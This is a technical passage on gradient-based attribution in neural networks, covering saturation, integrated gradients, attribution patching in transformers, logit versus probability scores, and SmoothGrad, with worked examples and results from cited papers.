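Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turn the first example into a general requirement, which they call Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Despite its name, this is a condition on contributions, not on sensitivity as defined earlier. The raw gradient fails this requirement on f, because the baseline 0 and the input 2 differ in one feature and give outputs 0 and 1, but the gradient at the input is 0.

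The axiom allows a method to give both a and b a score of zero at (1, 1). It doesn't apply to y with the baseline (0, 0), because both features differ. With the baseline (0, 1), only a differs, but the output is 1 at both points, so the axiom again doesn't apply. A stronger condition, such as completeness, would rule out these zero scores, because it requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

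A derivative doesn't measure contribution, so a dark pixel in a saliency map is no evidence that the network ignored that pixel, although people usually read it that way.

### Even and uneven saturation

Saturation doesn't explain why a saliency map misses a feature if it shrinks every gradient by the same factor. The map shows relative brightness, and software usually scales it so that the largest value is white, so the scaled map wouldn't change.

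Take a score u = 3x₁ + x₂ and pass it through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the input (2, 2), u is 8 and σ(u) is 0.9997. The gradient of u is (3, 1), while the gradient of σ(u) is about (0.0010, 0.0003). Both entries have shrunk about 3,000-fold, but x₁ is still three times as bright as x₂. The same holds whenever the output is a rising function g of a single quantity u, because the chain rule multiplies every derivative by the same number, g′(u). If that number is exactly zero the map goes blank, and a blank map at least doesn't point anywhere wrong. (Softmax is a less simple case, because it also brings in the logits of other classes.)

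So saturation misplaces the highlight only if it is uneven, meaning that it flattens the response to some features more than to others. Adding a third input to the function y gives an example:

F = min(1, a + b) + 0.1c.

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.1 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.1). After scaling, c is white and the other two are black. Yet removing c lowers the output only from 1.1 to 1.0, while removing a and b together lowers it to 0.1. The map shows the minor feature and nothing else. (Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.)

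In F, the features that matter most are the saturated ones. A deep network has thousands of ReLUs, each flattening its own part of the computation, so we should expect some features to saturate more than others. We would need experiments to tell how often this is severe enough to hide the deciding feature.

### Dimming photographs

In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, the network from the reflex camera example. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs and multiplied every pixel by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). At each step they recorded the softmax score of the class the network had assigned to the original.

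The score levelled off for all 30 images, for most of them at about α = 0.2 (a fifth of full brightness). This happened even for images whose final score was well below 1, so the ceiling on probabilities can't be the whole reason. The logits levelled off too. Sundararajan and colleagues also compared each layer's activations (the output values of its units) for the dimmed and original images. In every layer they plotted, the difference changed less and less as the image got brighter. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance to the original activations was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6.

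These curves are weaker evidence of saturation than they may seem. As the image brightens, the slope of the score is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's original value times its gradient in the dimmed image. A flat curve shows that this sum is near zero, but positive and negative terms can cancel even when the individual gradients are not near zero. For example, dimming both inputs of S = a/(a + b) by the same factor from (1, 1) leaves S at ½, although the gradient at (1, 1) is (¼, −¼). A classifier that had learned to ignore overall brightness would therefore show flat curves even without any saturated pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues consider GoogLeNet's robustness to brightness natural, since its training data presumably included some dark pictures. The cosine distance has a similar weakness, because it ignores the overall size of the activations.

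The gradients provide more direct evidence. For the reflex camera photograph, the average size of the pixel gradients was much larger at low brightness than at full brightness, where it was nearly zero. In the dimmer versions, the pixels with the largest gradients lay on the camera, but as the image got brighter, the area above the camera gained importance. Uniform saturation would have left the largest gradients in the same place, so this shift is evidence of uneven saturation in a trained network. However, this is only one photograph, and gradients taken on a darkened image describe the network's response to that image, not to the original.

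They found flattening in two other kinds of network. A network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target saturated only for α between 0.9 and 1. For an LSTM language model, they scaled the vectors that represent the first ten words of each of 20 passages. In all but one passage, the score for the next word started near zero, varied in the middle and became flat near α = 1. The amount of saturation therefore seems to depend a good deal on the network and its inputs.

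Saturation was already known to hinder training, because a unit with no gradient learns nothing, yet GoogLeNet is both accurate and saturated. To explain this, Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features are not saturated early in training, and become so only after the network has learned those features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary.

If this is right, the features the network learned best would go dark in a saliency map, while weaker cues that still make small adjustments to the score would stay bright, as c does in F. But they did not test this idea. A test would require following the gradients of known features through training, and they measured only networks that had finished training.

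### Erasing parts of digits

An experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They trained a convolutional network with an accuracy of 99.2% on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The task for each attribution method was to turn one digit into another by erasing ink, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6:

1. Score every pixel for the original class and for the target class.
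2. Subtract the second score from the first, so that a high value marks a pixel that favours the original digit over the target.
3. Erase the pixels with the highest positive values, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image.
4. Measure how far the network's log-odds have moved from the original class towards the target.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 images of the original class from the test set. Integrated gradients and gradient × input did about equally well. If saturation often hid important pixels, integrated gradients should have done clearly better, because the path from a black image to the digit includes the stretch where the score is still rising. Using ten intervals instead of five to approximate the integral made little difference, so a crude approximation probably doesn't explain the result. They concluded that saturation is not a common failure on MNIST.

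DeepLIFT, the paper's own method, performed best in the test. It passes differences from a reference input back through the network instead of gradients, and it has two rules for nonlinear units. The simpler rule, Rescale, is enough to give a and b non-zero scores in the function y. The other, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. RevealCancel gave the best results, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made them worse. DeepLIFT's advantage here therefore seems to come more from how it handles opposing contributions than from how it fixes saturation.

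This result fits poorly with the idea that gradients saturate once a network has learned its features well, since a network with 99.2% accuracy has presumably done so. But it doesn't refute the findings on GoogLeNet. MNIST digits are simple, the network had only two convolutional layers, and the test compared scores for two classes, so anything that affected both equally cancelled out. The test also used gradient × input rather than the raw gradient. The experiment does show that high accuracy alone isn't enough reason to assume a network has saturated.

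### Attribution patching in transformers

These networks are all small or old by current standards. Today's language models are transformers, and researchers who study them often want to know which internal components matter for a prediction, as well as which words. A component can be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between word positions.

The standard test is activation patching. Suppose a model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and predicts "Spain". The researcher runs the model again on the same prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the value it had on a prompt about Beijing. The change in the output is the component's effect. This is occlusion inside the network, with the Beijing prompt supplying the reference value.

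Every component needs its own run, and there may be a great many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed earlier, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to a),

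where a is the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ is its activation on the second, and the gradient comes from the first. This is gradient × input with a different reference, and it fails in the same way. If the gradient at a is zero, the estimate is zero, however large the difference between the prompts.

Attention makes saturation likely. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can read from. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one position already has nearly all the weight, raising its score or slightly lowering it barely changes the weights.

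Suppose the position has a weight of 0.999. The derivative of its weight with respect to its score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. If patching the key lowers the score by 10, the linear estimate of the drop in weight is 0.01. The weight actually falls to 0.04, a drop of 0.96, so the estimate is nearly a hundred times too small.

Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models, where they tested sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the largest model's components on the city prompt by true effect and by estimated effect. Many of the components that mattered but had a low estimate were queries and keys for which patching changed the attention weights a great deal. The correction is to compute the new attention weights exactly after patching the query or key, and to use the gradient only from the weights onwards. Doing this for all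 queries and keys takes less compute than two more forward passes, and it removed most of the misses among attention components on that prompt.

They also describe misses that have nothing to do with flatness. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. A linear estimate of −0.999 for the indirect effect would be only 11% off, but it would shrink the estimated total to 0.001. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This prevents the same cancellation from occurring in every pass. Of the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from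 cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation doesn't explain it.

Attribution patching is still useful despite both problems. It took far less compute than the other approximations tested, and with both corrections it missed only a small minority of the important components. But misses are more serious than false alarms here because they are harder to catch. A researcher can catch a false alarm by patching the components with the highest estimates, but this check skips a component whose estimate is near zero.

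### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea behind integrated gradients to this problem. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between a model's components (GPT-2 small has 32,491) using gradients averaged over five blends of the original prompt's input and a second prompt's input, so a near-zero gradient at the original prompt no longer decides the score. They used the best-scored connections to build a circuit, a small part of the model that is meant to carry out one task. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when activations from the second prompt replace those outside the circuit.

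EAP-IG improved on ordinary attribution patching most clearly in subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Ordinary attribution patching produced no working circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because it left out the connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer. A faithful circuit needs that connection, and every other method scored it highly. On hypernymy (naming the category that diamonds belong to), the ordinary method's circuit with 2,000 connections was halfway to full faithfulness, while the circuit from the best version of EAP-IG was fully faithful.

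The gain was small or absent on other tasks. In indirect object identification, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching soon passed 0.8.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether EAP-IG works because it estimates the true effects more accurately. Its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all connections agreed less well with activation patching than the ordinary method's did. It did better on roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a circuit. Averaging along a path therefore recovers some important connections without improving the estimates in general.

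Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common output measure, always has a gradient of zero at the original prompt. It measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's. Before any patching, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient with respect to every component is zero, whether or not anything has saturated. Gradients at the blends don't have this problem.

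Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that much of a straight path between two prompts can still lie in flat regions. For one connection in the name task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. These flat parts add almost nothing to the exact integral, but with only five sample points, three fall inside them or on their edge, which leaves a coarse estimate of the rest. Their method uses the model's gradient to choose each step so that the model's output moves closer to its output on the other prompt.

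With 97.5% of the connections removed from GPT-2 small, faithfulness on the name task was 56.9% for ordinary attribution patching, 62.4% for EAP-IG and 80.1% for the adaptive path. The gaps were smaller on a task about comparing years, where the three methods reached 96.3%, 97.6% and 99.8%. The adaptive path took almost five times as long as EAP-IG (232.5 seconds against 49.7 on the name task). Both used five steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well EAP-IG would do with the same computing time.

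### Redundant positions in attention

Attention can saturate much like the function y = min(1, a + b). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that reads from three positions holding the values 1, 1 and 0, with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, softmax shifts its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output stays at 1. If we remove the first two positions' scores, the weight shifts to the third position and the output drops to 0.

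To see what happens to the gradient, let z be the output, aⱼ the attention score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the derivative of z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), with the sum over all other positions k.

The gradient with respect to a position's score depends on how its g differs from the g of other positions with substantial weight. In the example, g is (1, 1, 0), so the sum for the first position is 0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. Its score therefore has a gradient of 0, even though its weight has a gradient of 1.

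Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It differs from the saturated attention that Kramár and colleagues describe, because softmax responds most strongly to a change in score when the weight is 0.5. Recomputing the weights exactly doesn't help, because patching one key really leaves the output unchanged.

In tests on language models, Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience, but they also found that removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

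To fix this, they make softmax less sharp during the backward pass by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2. Positions with other values then get more weight in the formula, and the gradient no longer vanishes. With scores of 6, 6 and 0 for the three positions above, the first position's gradient becomes at least nine times as large. They combine this with two other changes to backpropagation in a method called GIM. On a benchmark of circuits in four language models, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching.

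Most of that gain may come from the other two changes, which deal with normalisation layers and with products of two activations. Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time in a related test on input words. Removing the temperature usually made little difference and sometimes improved the results, while removing either of the others often made them much worse. Self-repair does occur, but how much it contributes to the errors of gradient methods is still uncertain.

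### Second derivatives and exact measurements

Correcting the step where a component feeds into softmax would be enough if most of the error arose there. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, conclude that for attention heads and neurons it mostly arises further on, in the rest of the network. They write the true effect as a Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, then

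true effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, so it ignores curvature. For neurons, the second derivative through the whole network differed from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function by factors of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

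They compute the second term for the whole network with one extra backward pass. If δ is large, they can also split it into several steps and add up the corrected estimates. The table gives the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is factual recall.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
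|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. One corrected step raised its rank to 12th, but on factual recall, even five steps left nearly all of the error.

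Second derivatives do little to correct for strong saturation. Baehrens and colleagues noted in 2009 that they don't help where a function is flat. The second derivative of f at x = 2 is also zero, so the correction adds nothing. In the attention example above, it changes the estimated fall in the weight from 0.01 to 0.06, but the true fall is 0.96. Taking several steps works better because the later steps leave the flat region. Going from x = 2 to 0 in five steps gives an estimated change in f of −0.8, close to the true −1.

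Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that a few components account for most of the error in the estimates (four of them for 80% of it in a demonstration on GPT-2), and that the estimates for the same components tend to be wrong on many prompts of one task. To correct the estimates for a single prompt, they patch a sample of neurons exactly and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. They also report gains on a 32-billion-parameter model.

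Such a shift improves the average but can't single out a missed neuron, because every unmeasured neuron gets the same correction. Measurements from earlier prompts give each component its own correction, so one that attribution patching regularly underestimates can move up the ranking. For attention heads on factual recall, these corrections reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

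Both of these 2026 methods are meant to reproduce the effect of patching one component at a time. By that standard, GIM was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks on which Zhang and Wang compared them, which is unsurprising because GIM was designed to estimate joint effects. But for the function y at (1, 1), masking either a or b alone has exactly zero effect, so a method that reproduced these effects perfectly would still give zero to both of the inputs that produced the output.

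## The choice of output score: evidence for a class or evidence against its rivals

A saliency map also depends on the output from which the backward pass starts. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability, which can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. But a feature that raises the logit of one class may raise those of its rivals just as much, in which case it doesn't help the classifier choose between them.

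### Features that several classes share

Suppose a network computes the tiger logit as 5·fur + 1·stripes and the lion logit as 5·fur. The gradient of the tiger logit is (5, 1), so the map shows fur five times as bright as stripes. But fur raises both logits equally, so only the stripes feature distinguishes the two classes. The difference between the logits equals the value of stripes, and its gradient is (0, 1). If there are no other classes, removing the fur changes neither probability.

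Nothing has saturated here. The logit really does depend on fur, but the decision between tiger and lion does not.

### The gradient of a probability

Softmax gives class c the probability p_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the logit of class k. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σₖ pₖ∇Sₖ.

The second term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can move ∇S_c inside the sum. Multiplying by p_c then turns the gradient of the logarithm into the gradient of the probability itself:

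∇p_c = p_c Σₖ pₖ(∇S_c − ∇Sₖ), with the sum over all rivals k.

The gradient of p_c compares a feature's effect on S_c with its effect on each rival's logit, giving the most weight to the likeliest rivals. *ECSEL* (2026) points out that a feature therefore raises p_c only if it raises S_c by more than its weighted average effect on all the logits. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe the extreme case, in which a feature raises every logit at the same rate and its probability gradient is zero, however high that rate is.

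The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_c. If we divide each by this total to get weights αₖ that add up to 1, the formula becomes

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c)(∇S_c − Σₖ αₖ∇Sₖ).

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call the last bracket the weighted contrast. The factor in front of it shrinks as the network becomes more confident, as it does for an attention weight close to 1. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples with missing data, uses the logit because of this shrinkage.

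The shrinkage matters when we compare gradient sizes between inputs, but within one map it reduces every value by the same factor, so rescaling the map removes it. We can also avoid it by using the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), whose gradient equals the weighted contrast. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues for log-odds in a related task, tracing a language model's output back to its training documents.

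### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a more general objection to logit gradients. Their argument has four steps:

1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a number t to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^t, which cancels.
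2. The number may vary with the input. For any function g(x), a network with logits Sₖ(x) + g(x) therefore gives every input the same probabilities as the original network.
3. The new network's logit gradients are ∇Sₖ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, they can look like anything.
4. Two networks that always give the same probabilities discriminate between the classes in the same way.

The gradient of a single logit therefore need not reflect how the classifier discriminates between classes. In the example above, adding g = −5·fur removes fur from the tiger map. Adding g = 100·grass makes grass the brightest feature in the map, although grass has no effect on any probability.

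The first three steps are algebra. The fourth is hard to deny for a reader who wants to know why a photograph got one label and not another. Someone who studies a network's internal computations could still reject it, because one of the networks does compute something about grass.

A better reply is that nobody adds such a g, and that training does not produce arbitrary logits. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to logit k is pₖ − tₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, whatever a training step adds to the last layer's weights for some classes, it takes away from the weights for others. The average of these weights over all classes keeps its small random starting value, so training has no tendency to build up a large g common to every logit. (Optimisers such as Adam, which scale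 each weight's step separately, upset the exact balance.)

An observation by Wang and Wang fits this. They subtracted the average map of the other 199 classes from Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of 200 bird species, and the maps hardly changed. They attribute this partly to dividing by 199, but averaging would preserve a component common to all classes. More likely, there was little common component to remove. Lerma and Lucas warn that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they don't report such a pair.

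The shift argument therefore establishes only what a logit gradient could show, which may not be what it usually shows. Fur is still a problem, because in a network with 1,000 classes it can raise the logits of fifty animals and lower the rest. This leaves the average unchanged but doesn't help tell a tiger from a lion.

### Why logit gradients often look meaningful

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients have so much recognisable structure if they could be arbitrary. They answer by treating exp(S_c(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of image x and class c. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the softmax probabilities, so this reading is consistent with the classifier. If the classes are equally common, ∇S_c is then the gradient of the log-density of images of class c, and it points towards changes that would make the image more typical of that class.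 A tiger's fur would be bright in the saliency map because tigers have fur, whether or not fur helps to distinguish them from lions.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Besides a normal network, they trained one with an extra term that pulled its implied density towards that of the real images, one with a term that pushed that density away, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients uphill, and had a separate classifier label them. It recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the normal network, 73% from the one with improved density, 16% from the one with worsened density and 80% from the one with the gradient penalty.

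The gradients of the second and fourth networks were also better at finding pixels that could be removed without reducing accuracy. They did better than the normal network's own gradients even when the pixels were removed from that network's inputs. This supports the idea that such maps show what is typical of a class, but it is hard to reconcile with reading a map as a description of one particular network.

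Two results count against the density account. The normal network's implied density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so it can't have matched the real distribution closely. The gradient penalty also beat density training at generating recognisable images, which suggests that smoothness may explain much of the gain. Srinivas and Fleuret still advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They add that the loss gradient is not safe either, because a tiny but rapid ripple in the loss can greatly change its gradient.

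### What each score highlights

A third class shows how the available scores differ. Let the logit for cars be 3·wheels, and let the input have one unit of fur, one of stripes and no wheels. The logits for tiger, lion and car are then 6, 5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.730, 0.268 and 0.002. The gradients for "tiger" are:

| Score | Fur | Stripes | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
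| Logit minus the mean of all three logits | 1.67 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Tiger logit minus lion logit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.007 | 0.197 | −0.004 |
| Log-probability | 0.009 | 0.270 | −0.005 |
| Log-odds | 0.03 | 1 | −0.02 |

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean across classes when computing contributions to logits. This removes any g common to all the logits, but fur stays brightest because the mean gives the car, a very unlikely class, as much weight as the lion.

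The difference between two logits isolates the stripes, but someone has to choose the rival class. If the rival were the car, the gradient would be (5, 1, −3), and fur would rightly come first. Logit differences suit cases where the rival is obvious. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses them to study language model failures by comparing the wrong token a model preferred with a plausible alternative.

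The last three rows are proportional to one another, so they give the same map after scaling. Fur barely appears in that map, which can also be misleading. Removing the fur lowers the probability of "tiger" from 0.73 to 0.58, while removing the stripes lowers it to 0.50. Fur therefore matters about two thirds as much as stripes, yet its probability gradient is 30 times smaller. The fur has already lowered the probability of "car" to 0.002, so that class has almost no weight in the formula. Softmax itself causes this uneven saturation, which leaves the map dark where the evidence is against classes that already have very low probabilities.

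*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much the choice of score changes the ranking of the words in a prompt. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The 0.47 can't come from exact raw gradients at a single input, because the gradients of probability and log-probability then differ only by the positive factor p_c and must give the same ranking. It could come from a method that combines gradients from several inputs, since p_c changes from input to input. Lerma and Lucas saw this pattern in an example image, where probability and log-probability gave Grad-CAM maps that were hard to tell apart but clearly different maps with a method related to integrated gradients.

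There is still no standard output score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes logit gradients as more common in the field, but uses log-probability to stay close to the theory of training.

### How much the map changes with the class

If logit maps largely show features that classes share, maps of one image for different classes should look alike. Mahendran and Vedaldi reported in 2016 that raw gradient maps for different outputs were visually indistinguishable. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) followed this up with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they correlated the maps for the classes to which the network gave the highest and lowest probabilities.

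Summing the gradient over the channels with its signs intact gave a negative correlation between the two classes, so changes that raised one class's score tended to lower the other's. The usual saliency map drops the signs, so exactly opposite gradients produce identical maps. Some of the similarity between maps may therefore come from taking absolute values rather than from the network.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) made the same kind of comparison and found that raw gradient maps changed more with the class than those of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, but less than those of occlusion or Grad-CAM. In *Robust Explainability* (2021), Nielsen, Dera and colleagues compared seven methods on one image and also found that the maps changed little with the choice of class, except for Grad-CAM's.

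Grad-CAM is worse at distinguishing similar classes. Wang and Wang found that its maps for the two most likely bird species were nearly the same in photographs where the second species had a probability above 0.1. *CASE* (2025) found that many other methods that use a network's internal activations also produce nearly identical maps for different labels. Comparing the most and least likely classes is therefore an easy test, since classes such as cat and bed share few features.

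For one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. They computed a Grad-CAM map from the albatross logit and blurred the areas that counted against that class. This should have raised the albatross probability, but lowered it to 0.013. When they computed the map from the probability instead, the same procedure raised it to 0.835.

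### Tests of logits against probabilities

Wang and Wang also tested raw gradients on nine networks, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They changed every pixel very slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. Following the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while following the gradient of the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, obtained similar results but consider them unsurprising, because a test that measures probability naturally favours the gradient of the probability. They also repeated a test in which only the areas with positive Grad-CAM scores stay sharp. The second most likely bird species started with a 0.288 share of the top two classes' combined probability. Its share rose to 0.461 when the map was computed from the logit and to 0.759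 when it was computed from the probability. But on images with one dominant class, the two maps did equally well for that class (0.981 and 0.979, from a starting value of 0.985). The choice therefore seems to matter most when the network is undecided between similar classes.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids this circularity by planting in the images a trigger that is known to decide the class. Gradient methods gave considerably different results with the two scores, and located the trigger better with logits. This advantage may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because a trigger planted for one class is unlikely to be a feature that rival classes share.

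The newest comparison favours probabilities, though for a variant of integrated gradients. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probability to logit worsened the results in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Lerma and Lucas had already recommended probabilities for such methods, which also pass through inputs where the network is still undecided. They recommended logits for methods that use a single gradient, because the gradient of a probability can vanish.

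## Rapidly fluctuating gradients and averaging over noise

Whichever score we differentiate, the raw gradient comes from a single point, and the slope there can be very different from the slope right beside it. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(x/0.001).

The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, so a plot of f from 0 to 1 looks like a straight line. But the slope is

f′(x) = 1 + 10·cos(x/0.001),

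which swings between −9 and 11 and completes a cycle each time x grows by about 0.006. The wave is tiny but also very short, which makes it steep. The slope is negative at about 47% of all points, although f rises by about 1 for every unit of x, and at some points it is exactly zero. If x were the pixel that decided the class, a saliency map could show it as black or as very bright, depending on a difference in x that nobody could see.

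A ReLU network can compute a zigzag exactly but not a sine. As long as the same units stay on, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches on or off, the output changes continuously but the gradient jumps. If we replace the sine in f with a zigzag of the same height and length, the slope alternates between 7.4 and −5.4.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that rapid fluctuations in the gradient make saliency maps grainy. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They showed this for only one pixel in one photograph, and they call their explanation a conjecture.

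### Shattered gradients

Many authors support the conjecture with a result about training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2 and measured how strongly the derivatives at nearby inputs were correlated.

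In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but in a 24-layer network it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

Their theorem explains why depth has this effect. The gradient is a sum over all paths through units that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. For what they call a typical pair of inputs, half of the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's open paths that are also open for the other. With random weights, only shared paths make the two gradients correlated, so after L layers

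correlation = 1/2^L,

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Very close inputs have more units in common than a typical pair, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The evidence for nearby inputs comes from the measurements on the grid.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay. In the simplest version, the correlation for L layers is (3/4)^L. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard range, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L), where β is the weight given to each layer's own contribution. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1, compared with effectively zero for a plain network. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same trend in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

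The original work on shattered gradients examined why very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections, and did not study saliency maps. Later authors inferred the connection to saliency maps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, argues that an explanation based on a shattered gradient would inherit its noise. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still gives shattering as a reason why gradient-based maps can be unstable.

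This inference has two gaps. First, the analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Second, the analysis concerns how the gradient changes from one input to another, whereas a grainy map varies from pixel to pixel within one input. A linear model with irregular weights has a grainy map even though its gradient is the same at every input. Conversely, a network whose output oscillated with the overall brightness of the image could have a perfectly even map even though its gradient changed sharply between inputs.

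### SmoothGrad

If the slope at one point is unrepresentative, an average over the neighbourhood should be better. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ),

where S is the class score, n is the number of copies, and each εᵢ contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every pixel.

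In the example, noise with σ = 0.003 covers several cycles of the wave, so the steep rises and falls largely cancel. Averaging multiplies the wave's part of the slope by exp(−½(0.003/0.001)²) = exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. This reduces the swing from 10 to about 0.11, so the averaged slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

These figures assume an unlimited number of copies. The slope varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 copies would typically be off by about 1, which is as large as the slope we want to find. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

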